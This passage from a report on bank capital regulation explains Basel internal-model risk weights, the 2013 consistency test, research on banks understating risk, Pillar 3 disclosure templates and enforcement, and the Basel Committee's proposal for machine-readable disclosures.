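The problem is worse for safer borrowers, because their risk weights are more sensitive to the estimated PD and banks have less default data from which to estimate it. In the annex, doubling a large company's PD from 2% to 4% raises its risk weight by about a fifth, from 115% to 140%, while doubling it from 0.05% to 0.1% raises the weight by half, from 19.7% to 29.7%. At a PD of 0.05%, a bank expects one default a year among 2,000 such companies, so it has very little experience from which to tell a PD of 0.05% from one of 0.1%.

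K is proportional to LGD, so if Bank A estimated its LGD at 25% instead of 45%, its risk weight would fall to 38.7% and its capital ratio would rise to 20.7%.

### What the current standard changes

The current rules still calculate RWA from the same four inputs, according to the chapter on risk-weight functions in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*. The changes mostly limit the values a bank may use for those inputs.

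The companion chapter on risk components, also in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, sets a minimum probability of default (PD) of 0.05% for borrowers other than governments, up from 0.03% under Basel II. A bank's own estimates of loss given default (LGD) for unsecured corporate loans cannot be lower than 25%. Under the foundation approach, senior unsecured loans to non-financial companies now have an LGD of 40%.

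The Basel Committee also withdrew the advanced approach for borrowers whose losses are inherently hard to model, chiefly banks and large companies. For these borrowers, a bank may still estimate PD but must take LGD from the rulebook. The Committee removed the 6% scaling factor as well.

These limits on inputs do not bring the capital ratios of Bank A and Bank B closer together. Neither bank's PD estimate is near the floor, and an LGD of 40% lowers both risk weights by a ninth, to 61.9% and 82.1%. Their capital ratios become 12.9% and 9.7%, so the gap widens from 2.8 points to 3.2. Limits on inputs help when banks disagree about LGD or when one bank has an extremely low estimate, but they do not reduce differences caused by an ordinary disagreement over PD.

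### The Committee's 2013 test

The two banks above are invented, and real banks might agree more closely. This is hard to check because real banks own different loans, so a difference in average risk weight may reflect a real difference in risk. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that average credit risk weights under Basel II ranged from 11% to 62% in June 2012 data for 67 banks. Up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from differences in the banks' mix of assets, and a risk-sensitive rule is supposed to produce that variation.

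To isolate the remainder, the Committee gave 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank supplied its estimates of probability of default (PD) for the borrowers on the list and, if it used the advanced approach, loss given default (LGD). In most cases, the Committee told the banks to assume an ordinary senior unsecured loan, whatever they had actually lent. A similar test would separate differences in measurement from differences in risk in other fields where companies assess themselves, including AI.

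The portfolio was hypothetical, but banks could give estimates only for borrowers to which they had a real exposure, so most of the figures were ones they already used to calculate RWA. The Committee then worked out the risk weight that each bank's estimates implied for each borrower and compared it with the median across the banks.

The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky the borrowers were. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the estimates of loss given default (LGD) spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks used only a few LGD values, in effect applying one fixed number to most of the portfolio, and that number differed from bank to bank.

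The Committee measured the spread as the standard deviation of banks' risk weights, expressed as a percentage of the median. It then recalculated the risk weights after giving every bank the median probability of default, and again after giving every bank the median loss given default.

| Borrowers | Spread with banks' own estimates | Spread with the same PD | Spread with the same LGD |
|---|---|---|---|
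| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Large companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

LGD caused more of the disagreement than PD for all three types of borrower. This supports the later decision to stop lenders from estimating LGD themselves for banks and large companies. When LGD was the same, a spread of 24% for banks and 14% for companies remained, which suggests how much disagreement that decision would leave.

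To convert the spread into capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank reported a ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's risk weights with the median ones. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed between 9% and 11%. The lowest ratio was 7.8% and the highest was 11.8%. On average, the ratios moved by 0.8 percentage points.

If the two extreme banks had held the same assets and capital as a median bank with a ratio of 10%, they would have reported ratios of about 12.8% and 8.5%. So the gap between Bank A and Bank B, though large, is within the range the Committee found among real banks.

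Only two of the ten outliers would have reported a ratio more than one point lower with median weights. The other eight would have reported a higher ratio, because their own estimates were more cautious than the median. The exercise is therefore good evidence that banks' estimates are inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that they are systematically optimistic. The Committee also stresses that nobody knows the true risk, so the median can't be treated as correct. If most banks underestimated the risk of a borrower, the few that estimated it correctly would have looked like cautious outliers.

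The conversion into capital ratios also depends on large assumptions. The Committee applied each bank's average deviation to all its loans to governments, banks and companies, although the test covered less than 10% of the average bank's corporate exposures. It assumed no deviation in retail lending or in other risks. When it extended the deviations to all loans, including retail, the effect on capital ratios was much larger, but it advised caution because banks have more default data on retail borrowers and may disagree less about them.

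### Why the estimates differ

Supervisory staff visited 12 of the banks. Some outliers had applied data from medium-sized companies to large investment-grade ones. Others had so little information on losses that they relied on expert judgement. In a separate survey, almost all portfolios had more than five years of internal data behind their probability of default (PD) estimates, but only a quarter had more than ten, and even ten years may include only one recession or none.

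Banks also differ in the safety margins they add, how they adjust for the economic cycle and how they translate external credit ratings into PDs. National rules differ on when a late payer counts as in default. Each of these choices may be defensible. But a bank that adds a large margin because its data are poor will report a lower capital ratio than a bank that adds none, even if the second bank's data are just as bad.

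Choices made by the Committee's own members contributed to the variation, and the Committee did not want to eliminate all of it. If every bank used the same model, an error in the model would lead them all to take the same risk. Banks would also have less reason to improve their risk management if better estimates made no difference to their capital requirements. I find the first argument convincing as a case for banks using different models internally, but it is a poor reason to use those models for a ratio that outsiders want to compare.

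The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) records that Stefan Ingves, then the Committee's chairman, said some variation was to be expected with internal models but the amount observed needed further attention.

### Whether banks understate their risk

A bank with a low capital ratio gains more from an optimistic estimate than a bank with plenty of capital. If banks with low ratios are systematically more optimistic, honest disagreement doesn't fully explain the differences between banks' estimates. Several economists have looked for this pattern.

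Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks from 21 OECD countries that eventually received permission to use internal ratings. The ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets was lower once a bank had permission, especially among weakly capitalised banks and in countries with a weak legal framework for supervision. A lower ratio does not by itself show manipulation, because Basel II was meant to give safe loans lower weights, and banks may have moved into safer assets at the same time. The link with weak capital and weak supervision is harder to explain by these reasons, though weakly capitalised banks also had the most reason to reduce their actual risk.

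*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses loan-level data from Germany to compare banks' PD estimates with actual defaults. The estimates banks used for regulatory purposes were too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the 2016 version of the paper. An error of half a point is as large as the difference between Bank A and Bank B. Part of the shortfall could reflect the financial crisis, which fell within the period studied, because a PD is supposed to be a long-run average. But the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, even though they reported lower risk for those loans, which suggests they knew more about the risk than their regulatory estimates showed.

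Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company, so differences between borrowers could not explain the results. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans, and the pattern held within individual banks over time. Banks' average estimates of the probability of default differed by up to about one percentage point. Worse models at weak banks would not easily explain why a bank's estimates became more optimistic as its capital fell.

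The last study deals best with the objection that the loans were different, and the German study is the only one of the three to test the estimates against actual defaults. Together they make a good case that incentives bias some estimates, but not that every low risk weight is suspect. All three use data from before the current limits on inputs.

Supervisors have found errors too. The European Central Bank spent several years inspecting the internal models of 65 large euro-area banks. By the time it finished in 2021, its corrections had raised their RWA by about €275 billion. Some of that increase compensated for poor data or documentation, so the total does not measure deliberate understatement.

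### The inputs and the defaults: CR6 and CR9

In its 2013 report, the Committee proposed better disclosure as one remedy, including disclosure of how a bank's loans are distributed across its rating grades and the estimates attached to those grades. Banks now publish this information every six months in template CR6, which has a fixed format. Each row covers a range of PDs within one type of lending, and the columns include the exposure, the number of borrowers, the average PD, LGD and maturity, and the resulting RWA.

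For the two banks in the example, under the Basel II assumptions, the main entries would be as follows.

| CR6 entry | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| PD range | 0.50% to <0.75% | 0.75% to <2.50% |
| EAD | €1,000m | €1,000m |
| Average PD | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Average LGD | 45% | 45% |
| Average maturity | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| RWA | €696m | €923m |
| RWA ÷ EAD | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| Expected loss | €2.25m | €4.5m |

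An analyst can see that PD accounts for the whole gap in RWA, and can put Bank B's PD into Bank A's figures and recalculate the ratio, which no one could do from the headline figure alone. But CR6 does not name the borrowers. The Committee knew that its 32 banks were rating the same companies. An outsider comparing these two columns would not know this about Banks A and B, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that Bank A has safer customers.

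Template CR9 addresses this by putting predicted default rates beside actual ones. Banks publish it annually, with an average default rate over at least five years. If Bank A keeps predicting a 0.5% default rate and 1% of its borrowers default each year, its estimate is too low, whoever the borrowers are.

One year of results, however, is weak evidence of whether a PD estimate is accurate. Suppose the loans' true PD is 1%, twice Bank A's estimate. Under the formula's assumptions, the default rate in the median year would be 0.48%, because rare bad years pull the average up to 1%. Bank A would have fewer defaults than it predicted in about half of all years, and in those years CR9 would make it look slightly cautious. The error would show up sooner if defaults cluster less than the formula assumes, but even a five-year average can miss a recession.

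CR9 also covers only PD. The 2013 exercise found that LGD was the larger source of disagreement, and no equivalent template compares predicted with actual losses on defaulted loans. That gap matters less where the rules now fix LGD, but banks may still estimate LGD for governments, smaller companies and retail customers.

### A common yardstick: CMS1 and CMS2

An outsider would most like to compare a bank's modelled RWA with the RWA that the rulebook's weights would give for the same assets. Templates CMS1 and CMS2, which both have a fixed format, provide this comparison. CMS1 gives it every quarter for each type of risk, and CMS2 gives it every six months for each type of lending within credit risk.

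The Basel Committee illustrates CMS1 with an imaginary bank. The table combines three risks for which the two figures are equal, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Type of risk | Reported RWA ($) | Full standardised RWA ($) | Reported as % of standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 60 | 110 | 55% |
| Counterparty credit risk | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Securitisations | 10 | 13 | 77% |
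| Market risk | 40 | 55 | 73% |
| Credit valuation adjustment, operational and residual | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Total | 165 | 238 | 69% |

Of the $60 of credit RWA, the bank calculated $10 under the standardised approach and $50 with its models. If the $10 is the same in both columns, the models have halved the RWA on the remaining loans, from $100 to $50. A reader could not work this out without CMS1.

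For Bank A and Bank B, the template would correct the misleading impression left by CR6. Companies without a credit rating generally have a standardised weight of 100%, so if all the borrowers are unrated, both banks would show standardised RWA of €1,000 million and, on that basis, capital ratios of 8%. Readers could then see that the reported figures of €696 million and €923 million are products of the two models.

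But standardised weights achieve this agreement by ignoring most differences between borrowers. An unrated company with a true PD of 0.1% generally has the same 100% weight as one with a PD of 3%. If Bank C lends only to exceptionally safe unrated companies, its CMS figures could be identical to those of Bank A, which has underestimated its risk. A low modelled figure beside a high standardised one is a reason to question the bank, but answering that question requires other evidence, such as several years of CR9 data or the supervisor's own inspection.

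### The output floor

The output floor limits the difference shown in CMS1 by requiring total RWA to be at least 72.5% of the standardised figure. In the Committee's example, the standardised figure is $238, so the floor is $172.6 and the bank must add $7.6 to its RWA of $165. A capital ratio of 10% would fall to 9.6%.

The Basel II rules published by the BIS also set a floor when banks first adopted internal models, but it was temporary, at 95%, then 90% and then 80% of an amount based on the 1988 Accord. The present floor is permanent, and the Committee's timetable raises it in stages from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. Banks report their capital ratios with and without the floor in KM1.

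The floor works quite well for the two banks. At the current LGD of 40%, their capital ratios were 12.9% and 9.7%. If we again assume that the borrowers are unrated, the floor is €725 million. Bank A's RWA rises from €619 million to €725 million, and its ratio falls to 11.0%. Bank B's RWA of €821 million is already above the floor, so its ratio does not change. The gap between the ratios shrinks from 3.2 percentage points to 1.3.

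The remaining 1.3 points are the room a bank still has to raise its ratio by using more optimistic estimates, which works while its RWA is between 72.5% and 100% of the standardised figure. Once the floor applies, more optimistic estimates no longer raise the ratio, but a bank that really is safer can't report a lower RWA either. Bank C would have to report the same RWA as Bank A.

The floor also applies only to the total. In the Committee's example, reported credit RWA is 55% of the standardised amount, well below 72.5%, but the bank needs to add only $7.6 because its other risks bring the overall ratio up to 69%. If operational risk had been $50 instead of $30, the total would have been $185 against a floor of $187, and the adjustment would have fallen to about $2 with no change in the credit models. An analyst who checks only whether the floor applies could therefore miss an unusually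 low estimate in one portfolio, which CMS2 can help locate.

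## National rules, omissions and enforcement

A bank publishes CR9 or CMS1 only if its country's rules require it to, and those rules often differ from the Basel text. Even when the rules require a template, its figures may be missing, late or wrong unless somebody checks them.

### Four national versions

In the European Union, the Capital Requirements Regulation lists what banks must disclose, and a second regulation contains the templates, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts. Before the templates became law, the EBA included the Basel Committee's 2015 versions in guidelines. *EBA updates final guidelines on disclosure requirements for EU banking sector* (2017) explains that these guidelines specified how banks should present their disclosures without changing what they had to disclose.

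EU rules cover small banks as well as international ones, though small and simple banks have less to fill in. In Poland, 482 of the 507 banks subject to Pillar 3 are classed as small and simple, according to the EBA's *Peer Review on Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2026). The EU has also added templates on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. The EBA has since advised supervisors not to enforce some of these templates until a new version takes effect, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, has followed that advice.

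The UK inherited the EU's templates when it left, which is why HSBC, like EU banks, averages its liquid assets over 12 months. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) now keeps its own version of the templates in its rulebook and can relax the timetable. In 2020, the EBA published extra templates on Covid-19 measures shortly before the 30 June reporting date. The PRA let British banks publish that information separately from their main reports, according to Forvis Mazars' *PRA's position on EBA's additional reporting*.

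US banks use disclosure tables from their own regulators' capital rules, and the figures in them come from a different calculation. The largest US banks work out their capital ratios twice, once with risk weights set by the regulators and once with their own models, and must meet the minimum both times. The calculation with set weights leaves out operational risk. If HSBC left it out of its June 2026 figures, its CET1 ratio would be 16.2% instead of 14.1%. (A US bank would not gain that much overall, since the set weights for loans are often higher than a model's.)

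In March 2026, the three federal banking agencies proposed to replace the two calculations with one. The new approach would use standardised methods and apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). It would include operational risk, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). That would bring the US total closer to Basel's, but the credit RWA of the largest US banks would no longer depend on their own default estimates, while HSBC's still would.

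Comments on the proposal closed on 18 June, and Mayer Brown, another law firm, thought a final rule was likely later in the year. The official summary of the proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2026), does not mention the Basel templates. In a parallel notice, the three agencies asked for comments on extending their existing disclosure requirements for three years, with revisions.

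On 30 July 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), replaced the country's own "DF" disclosure tables with Basel-numbered templates in its *Seventh Amendment Directions* (2026). Table DF 11, for instance, becomes Template CC1. The directions cover commercial banks whether or not they are listed on a stock exchange. They take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first quarterly disclosures will cover the three months to the end of June.

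Much of the Indian text follows Basel closely, but a few changes affect what readers see. An Indian bank must black out the cells of a row that does not apply to it instead of deleting the row, which makes the gap easier to spot. Indian banks also get up to seven working days after their financial reports to publish their Pillar 3 disclosures, though this concession ends with the reports for March 2029. The set of templates is not yet complete, as the RBI (2026) said in a press release that it would issue those on market risk, operational risk, counterparty credit risk and leverage separately.

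### The first European reviews

European supervisors began reviewing Pillar 3 reports before common templates existed. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the EBA's predecessor, examined the 2008 reports of 25 large banks, 20 of them based in the EU. For most of these banks, 2008 was the first year of Pillar 3. CEBS's *Assessment of banks' Pillar 3 disclosures* (2009) graded how much detail the banks gave on each subject.

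| Subject | Detailed | Some detail | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, general | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Minimum capital requirements | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Securitisations | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Internal rating systems | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Standardised approach to credit risk | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Counterparty credit risk | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| Operational risk | 32% | 68% | 0% |

These grades are only a rough measure of compliance, because a subject may matter little to a particular bank. It is harder to excuse the bank that used the standardised approach to credit risk and disclosed nothing about it, or the many banks that gave too little information on how their risk estimates had compared with actual outcomes. CR9 now covers this comparison for defaults. Although EU law required banks to explain what they withheld, they hardly ever did, and CEBS could only assume that the missing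 items were confidential.

The reports were also hard to compare because they differed in format and timing. Twelve banks published a self-contained report, six put the information in a section of their annual report, and seven published a supplement that referred readers to the annual report. Publication dates ran from March to the end of May 2009. Only eight banks mentioned the formal disclosure policy that the law required them to have.

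CEBS decided not to issue guidance, expecting practice and market discipline to reduce the differences gradually. A year later, its *Follow-up review of banks' transparency in their 2009 Pillar 3 reports* (2010) found some improvement among 24 banks, including more detail on counterparty credit risk and operational risk. But many of the 19 banks whose 2011 data the EBA reviewed still fell short on market risk, credit risk and pay, as Risk.net reported in *EBA highlights shortfalls in Pillar III disclosure*. Three more years of practice had not solved the problem, which supports the Basel Committee's later decision to prescribe the forms.

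### Omissions after the templates

The EBA (2020) assessed the end-2018 reports of 12 systemically important banks and partially assessed their June 2019 reports. It concluded that common formats had made the figures more consistent and easier to compare, but found that banks still omitted information without giving a reason. CEBS had made the same complaint 11 years earlier.

*The open data revolution in banking falls short*, Risk.net's article on the review, reports that some mandatory templates were partly or wholly empty, with no explanation. Banks labelled the same template differently. Some Pillar 3 reports were appendices to interim reports or were hard to find on the bank's website. Banks also calculated changes between periods in different ways, which undermines flow statements such as CR8.

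Risk.net blamed the rules as well as the banks. At the time, European banks had to produce the full set of disclosures only once a year, so their interim reports were often minimal. JP Morgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were the only systemically important US banks that published a detailed breakdown of RWA for counterparty credit risk.

The EBA's sample was small and consisted of banks with large reporting departments, so it provides little evidence about smaller banks. For the doctoral thesis *Regulatory Risk Disclosure in the Banking Industry* (2021), Hofinger studied 30 large European banks from 2016 to 2018 and gave their reports an average quality score of 3.86 out of 5. The amount of information varied substantially between banks, and most reports were very hard to read. Hofinger's method relies largely on counting words, so a bank could score well even if its figures were wrong.

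### The effect of who enforces the rules

Some omissions may reflect honest difficulty with a new form. But banks also disclose more when they expect a supervisor to check. Evidence for this comes from a period when two sets of rules required the same information.

Under IFRS 7, an international accounting standard, companies must disclose the risks of their loans, securities and other financial instruments. Securities regulators were generally responsible for enforcing it. Pillar 3 of Basel II contained equivalent requirements, but banking supervisors enforced them and they took effect at a different time. In *A Tale of Two Supervisors*, Bischof, Daske and colleagues (2022) used this difference in timing to separate the effect of the enforcer from the effect of the rule. If only the wording of a rule mattered, banks already subject to IFRS 7 would have had nothing to add to their disclosures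 when Pillar 3 took effect.

The banks increased their risk disclosures substantially. The increase was larger where the central bank supervised banks and where banking supervisors had more resources. It was smaller where the securities regulator was an independent body, perhaps because such regulators had already enforced IFRS 7 more strictly. Banks under more pressure from the market also complied better. The extra disclosure made the banks' shares easier to trade, but only once banking supervisors were enforcing Pillar 3.

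The financial crisis could also explain why banks disclosed more, because Pillar 3 reached many European banks in 2008, when investors were demanding more information anyway. The differences between countries partly weaken this explanation, since a general response to the crisis would not obviously be stronger where supervisors had more resources. But those countries may differ in other ways too, and the study cannot show that a particular inspection caused a particular bank to disclose more.

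### How European supervisors check the reports now

The EBA's 2026 peer review examined six supervisors' work between June 2023 and June 2025 and rated each on four benchmarks. Italy and Portugal received the top rating on all four, and France on three. The ECB received the top rating on one and the second-highest on the other three. Poland was rated "partially applied" on all four, while Sweden was rated "not applied" on three and "partially applied" on the fourth.

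The most thorough supervisors check every bank they supervise. Analysts at the Bank of Italy go through a list of requirements for each smaller bank, answer yes, no or not applicable, and attach the page or file that supports each answer. They also compare the published figures with the bank's confidential returns. The Bank of Portugal makes similar comparisons. In its 2024 assessment, it asked 22 of the 23 smaller banks it supervises to republish information, and the vast majority did so on time.

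The ECB's teams checked templates line by line until 2022, when it ended the practice because the templates changed every year and the work was out of proportion to the risk. It now compares selected figures with the banks' returns once a year, and generally reads the accompanying narratives only if the figures look wrong. By 31 October 2025, 36 banks, about a third of those assessed, had republished their 2024 reports to correct mismatches. The exercise covers the main regulatory ratios and one chosen subject, which in those years was climate risk, where both the data and the templates were new. A republished report therefore does not necessarily mean that the bank's capital ratio was wrong.

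Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, does not regularly check Pillar 3 reports. It regards non-compliance as too small a threat to financial stability to justify assigning staff to the task. Its one recent review, in 2024, covered seven banks' ESG templates and ended in informal requests for corrections.

The number of recorded errors depends heavily on how closely a supervisor checks. Nobody has made the same comparison for Sweden's small banks as for Portugal's, so judging by corrections alone would make Portugal's seem much worse.

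### Signatures, audits and penalties

National rules sometimes demand more than the senior officer's attestation that Basel requires. In India, the officer who signs must be at board level or, for a foreign bank's branch, on its local management committee. In Portugal, the compliance function, the supervisory body and the management body must each state whether the bank's process for producing the information is adequate, and an outside firm periodically assesses that process. These safeguards evidently did not prevent mistakes, because nearly all the smaller Portuguese banks had to republish information.

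Sweden relies on auditors instead. On the grounds that the public has an interest in banks' detailed capital figures, Swedish law requires banks to include them in their financial statements, which auditors examine. This is a reasonable defence of Finansinspektionen's approach for the capital ratio, since an audited ratio may be more useful to an investor than a supervisor's check that every template is present. The audit does not necessarily cover the rest of the Pillar 3 report, so the defence is poor there.

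India may be moving slightly in the opposite direction. TaxGuru's *RBI Amends Commercial Bank Financial Disclosure Directions Effective April 1, 2027* reports that the RBI will remove the liquidity coverage ratio from its disclosure rules for financial statements from that date. Banks will publish the ratio under Pillar 3, which requires only internal review. Unless auditors also examine the Pillar 3 report, the ratio will have less assurance than before.

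Supervisors can impose serious penalties but prefer to ask for a correction. France's supervisor starts with an email and moves to a registered letter if the problem is serious or persists. It does not typically use formal notices or fines for Pillar 3, because it finds that emails work. Polish law allows warnings, then fines and the suspension of board members for up to 12 months. However, the EBA found limited evidence that the department in charge of commercial banks had taken any remedial action. The ECB refers the most severe cases to its sanctions division, such as an omission that could significantly affect the decisions of someone relying on the report.

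Most banks that publish a faulty template, then, will probably only have to publish it again. This corrects the record, but slowly. The ECB's annual comparison takes six to seven months, and its cut-off for corrections to the 2024 reports came ten months after the end of the year they described. An investor who relied on the original figures that spring would have made a decision long before the correction appeared.

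Supervisors also have little formal power over a bank that follows the rules but uses its discretion to present itself favourably. Bischof, Elfers and Rudolf (2024) note in *Can Supervisors Enforce Transparent Reporting* that formal enforcement is not an option in such cases under accounting rules. The same is largely true of the internal models behind Pillar 3, because a bank with overly optimistic estimates can still pass all these disclosure checks.

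## Who reads the reports and how they obtain the data

The harm caused by an error in a Pillar 3 report depends on who uses the report. There is little direct evidence about who does, and much of the recent evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the answer, which were responding to the Basel Committee's December 2025 consultation on publishing Pillar 3 figures in machine-readable form. The Committee accepted comments until 5 March 2026 and held calls in early February at which users of the data described their work.

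### The known users

Credit rating agencies are the best-documented users. They judge how likely a bank is to repay its debts, and many investors rely on their ratings instead of studying the bank's disclosures. Drawing on the February calls, UK Finance (2026), a trade body for more than 300 British banking and finance firms, reports that some agencies have used AI tools, combined with conventional programs, to extract figures from Pillar 3 reports for human analysts to examine. At some agencies, people still collect and type in some of the data.

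Rating agencies can also ask banks directly for particular Pillar 3 figures in a convenient format, and banks send them. UK Finance says such requests are rare and concludes that there is little unmet demand. But a private investor or a doctoral student is unlikely to get the same service from a large bank, and figures do less for market discipline when only well-connected readers can easily use them.

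Risk managers use the reports too. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (2026), or GARP, which runs a leading certification programme for risk managers, has built its own worldwide database of Pillar 3 figures, which it uses for research and for studies for institutional clients. Users of the database compare banks, analyse portfolios, prepare reports for management and make decisions about risk. GARP also runs benchmarking studies with financial firms, so some of the demand for the data probably comes from banks that want to compare themselves with their rivals.

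Supervisors need Pillar 3 disclosures less for the banks they oversee, because those banks send them confidential returns. For foreign banks, the public figures may be the easiest to obtain. UK Finance sees little other value in the Committee's plans, but it accepts that a global database would help regulators compare banks across borders.

Bond investors and share analysts matter most to the theory of market discipline because they decide or influence what a bank pays for its funding. They are also the hardest to observe. Neither UK Finance nor GARP estimates how many of them open a Pillar 3 report, and an investor who relies on a credit rating or a commercial database may use the figures without opening the report.

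### What web traffic can show

UK Finance's members say that the Pillar 3 reports on their websites typically get very little traffic, though the trade body gives no visitor numbers. It attributes the low traffic to the same or similar information being available elsewhere, such as in annual reports and quarterly statements.

Low traffic has at least two other possible explanations. Hofinger found in the study of large European banks that the reports are long and difficult, so readers may have given up on them. Alternatively, a few specialists may read them on behalf of many others. If a rating analyst downloads a report and changes the bank's rating as a result, the bank's website records one visit, even though thousands of bondholders may act on the new rating.

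If people already get what they need from banks' annual reports, a better format for Pillar 3 will attract few new readers. But if the current format is putting them off, use should rise once the data are easier to obtain. Visits to the existing PDFs cannot show which explanation is right, because they measure demand only for data in an inconvenient format.

Traffic figures are also a poor measure of how valuable the reports are in a crisis. Creditors who have ignored a bank's liquidity ratio for years may urgently want it when the bank is in trouble. This is a reason to keep publishing the reports even when few people read them, but it does not by itself justify spending millions on a new format.

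### The cost of extracting figures from PDFs

Most banks publish their disclosures only as PDFs, which makes the data difficult to aggregate, process and compare, according to a press release from the Basel Committee (2025). A PDF records where each character belongs on the page, but often not which row and column a number belongs to. A human reader can see this at once, but a program has to infer it from the layout and can make mistakes when a heading covers two columns or a footnote number appears next to a value.

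Such a program could misread HSBC's June 2026 report in several ways. Total RWA is 906.4 in KM1 and 906,417 in OV1, because KM1 is in billions of dollars and OV1 is in millions. A program that misses the unit will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. In CR8, a program that always takes the last column would mistake a year's change for a quarter's.

GARP had many such problems when it built its database. Banks restructured or relabeled their tables, which made it extremely hard to load the data automatically. The team also had to identify each bank consistently, track mergers and other corporate changes, and handle different currencies and units. Reporting dates differ too. Canadian banks, for example, end their financial year in October, so comparing them with HSBC means using dates that only roughly match.

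Every user who wants the data has to repeat this work or pay someone else to do it. Suppose that 20 organisations each collect figures from 100 banks every quarter. Together they do 2,000 conversions, whereas the banks could do 100, one each. This comparison leaves out the banks' costs, which may be much higher per report than the users' costs. Even so, the market may supply too little of this work, because a bank that pays for the conversion gets only a small part of the benefit.

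Accuracy is another difficulty. If each of those 100 reports contained 3,000 figures and a program read 99.9% of them correctly, it would still get 300 wrong every quarter, and the user would not know which ones. Checks between templates would catch some errors, such as a misread total that no longer equalled the sum of its rows, but might miss a misread default rate in one row of CR6.

Even an accurate copy of the data can go out of date because, according to GARP, banks periodically change published figures without flagging the change. Pillar 3 data for US banks have been available in machine-readable form for many years, so GARP can track these revisions automatically. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, it counted 1,555 revisions by 41 banks, or nearly five per bank per quarter, affecting 328 metrics. In 16% of cases, the figure changed by more than half of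 its original value.

These numbers don't measure how serious the errors were, because a change of more than 50% may be to a tiny item, and GARP does not say how many revisions affected a capital ratio. But an analyst who had copied the original figures from PDFs would have had to compare the old and new documents to find any of the revisions.

### The Basel Committee's proposal

After its November 2025 meeting, the Basel Committee (2025) announced that it would consult on making Pillar 3 data machine-readable, and described easier access to the data as an important public good. It published the consultation paper that December, with the changes planned to start on 1 January 2029.

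The Basel Committee defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can easily process without human intervention and without loss of meaning. A spreadsheet of unlabelled numbers meets only the first condition, because a program can load it but nothing in the file indicates whether 14.1 is a percentage or an amount in billions.

Banks would have to add technical information, such as the bank's identity, the reporting currency and the unit, along with a link to the ordinary report, but they would not have to disclose any new information about their risks. The requirement would cover at least 60 of the 67 templates that contain figures, and the Committee asked whether it should also cover the other seven.

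GARP wants five of those seven included, among them CC2, which links a bank's regulatory capital to its published balance sheet. Feedback on its research has persuaded GARP that market discipline is much stronger when readers can reconcile the regulatory figures with other public accounts. CC2 is difficult to include because its rows follow each bank's own balance sheet and so differ from bank to bank.

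#### Formats and the taxonomy

In the simplest format, comma-separated values (CSV), a file consists of plain text with commas between the items. A simplified entry for HSBC's total RWA might read:

HSBC, 2026-06-30, OV1, row 29, column a, 906417, USD million

JSON, another simple format, labels each item, so the number would appear beside a name such as "value". Both formats are easy to produce but have little built-in protection against mistakes. If someone typed 90641 instead of 906417, the file would still be valid.

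The Committee therefore also proposes data exchange standards, which add rules about what the data mean and how to check them. These include XBRL, which many companies already use for financial reporting, and SDMX, which statistical agencies use. In XBRL, the number would carry a tag identifying it as risk-weighted assets, and a validation rule could reject a file in which the rows of OV1 did not add up to the total. Like the linkages between templates, these checks test only consistency.

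The tags come from a taxonomy, a structured list that gives each data item a name and a place in a hierarchy. The Committee plans one taxonomy for all countries and a table that maps national labels to it. A program could use that table to find operational risk in both HSBC's OV1 and the Basel version, even though their row numbers differ.

Different labels are easier to map than different definitions. The taxonomy could give HSBC's 12-month average of liquid assets and Basel's quarterly average separate tags, or link them and warn the user. It could not convert one into the other without daily data, which HSBC does not publish.

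#### Where the data would be

The Committee would let each country choose between two ways of publishing the files. Under the decentralised approach, which Australia and Brazil already use, banks put the data on their own websites. The supervisor keeps a list of the banks' web addresses, which a program can read to find each bank's files. Under the centralised approach, banks send their data to a single repository, usually run by a public authority. The European Union, Switzerland and the United States already collect some Pillar 3 data centrally, though the scope and methods differ.

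Banks that host the data on their own websites can publish almost immediately, and the supervisor does not have to spend money collecting the data. A central repository is more convenient for users, especially amateurs, and is less likely to have broken links. It also spares small banks the cost of building machine-readable websites. The Committee would require a country to apply the same approach to all its internationally active banks, so that users would not have to search both a repository and individual bank websites.

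With a central repository, only the repository's operator would have to use the common format. Banks could keep sending data in the format their supervisor already accepts, and the operator would convert it. This makes the proposal much cheaper for banks in countries that already collect the relevant figures.

Access would be free and require no login. Users could copy, process and republish the data, including for commercial purposes, as long as they named the original source. These conditions could matter as much as the file format, since a licence that banned republication would stop GARP or anyone else from turning the data into a public comparison.

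#### Text and old reports

The Committee does not propose to require a structured format for text. Users told it that extra structure would add little to what their text-analysis tools can already do, and banks said that it would be cumbersome to supply. Banks would only have to publish the ordinary report as a searchable PDF, with no password and no scanned pages of text.

Banks would not have to convert reports from earlier years, and GARP agrees with that. The first machine-readable files would therefore contain only a short history, mostly from templates such as KM1 that show previous quarters. Anyone studying how a bank's default estimates had changed since 2020 would still need the PDFs.

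### The responses

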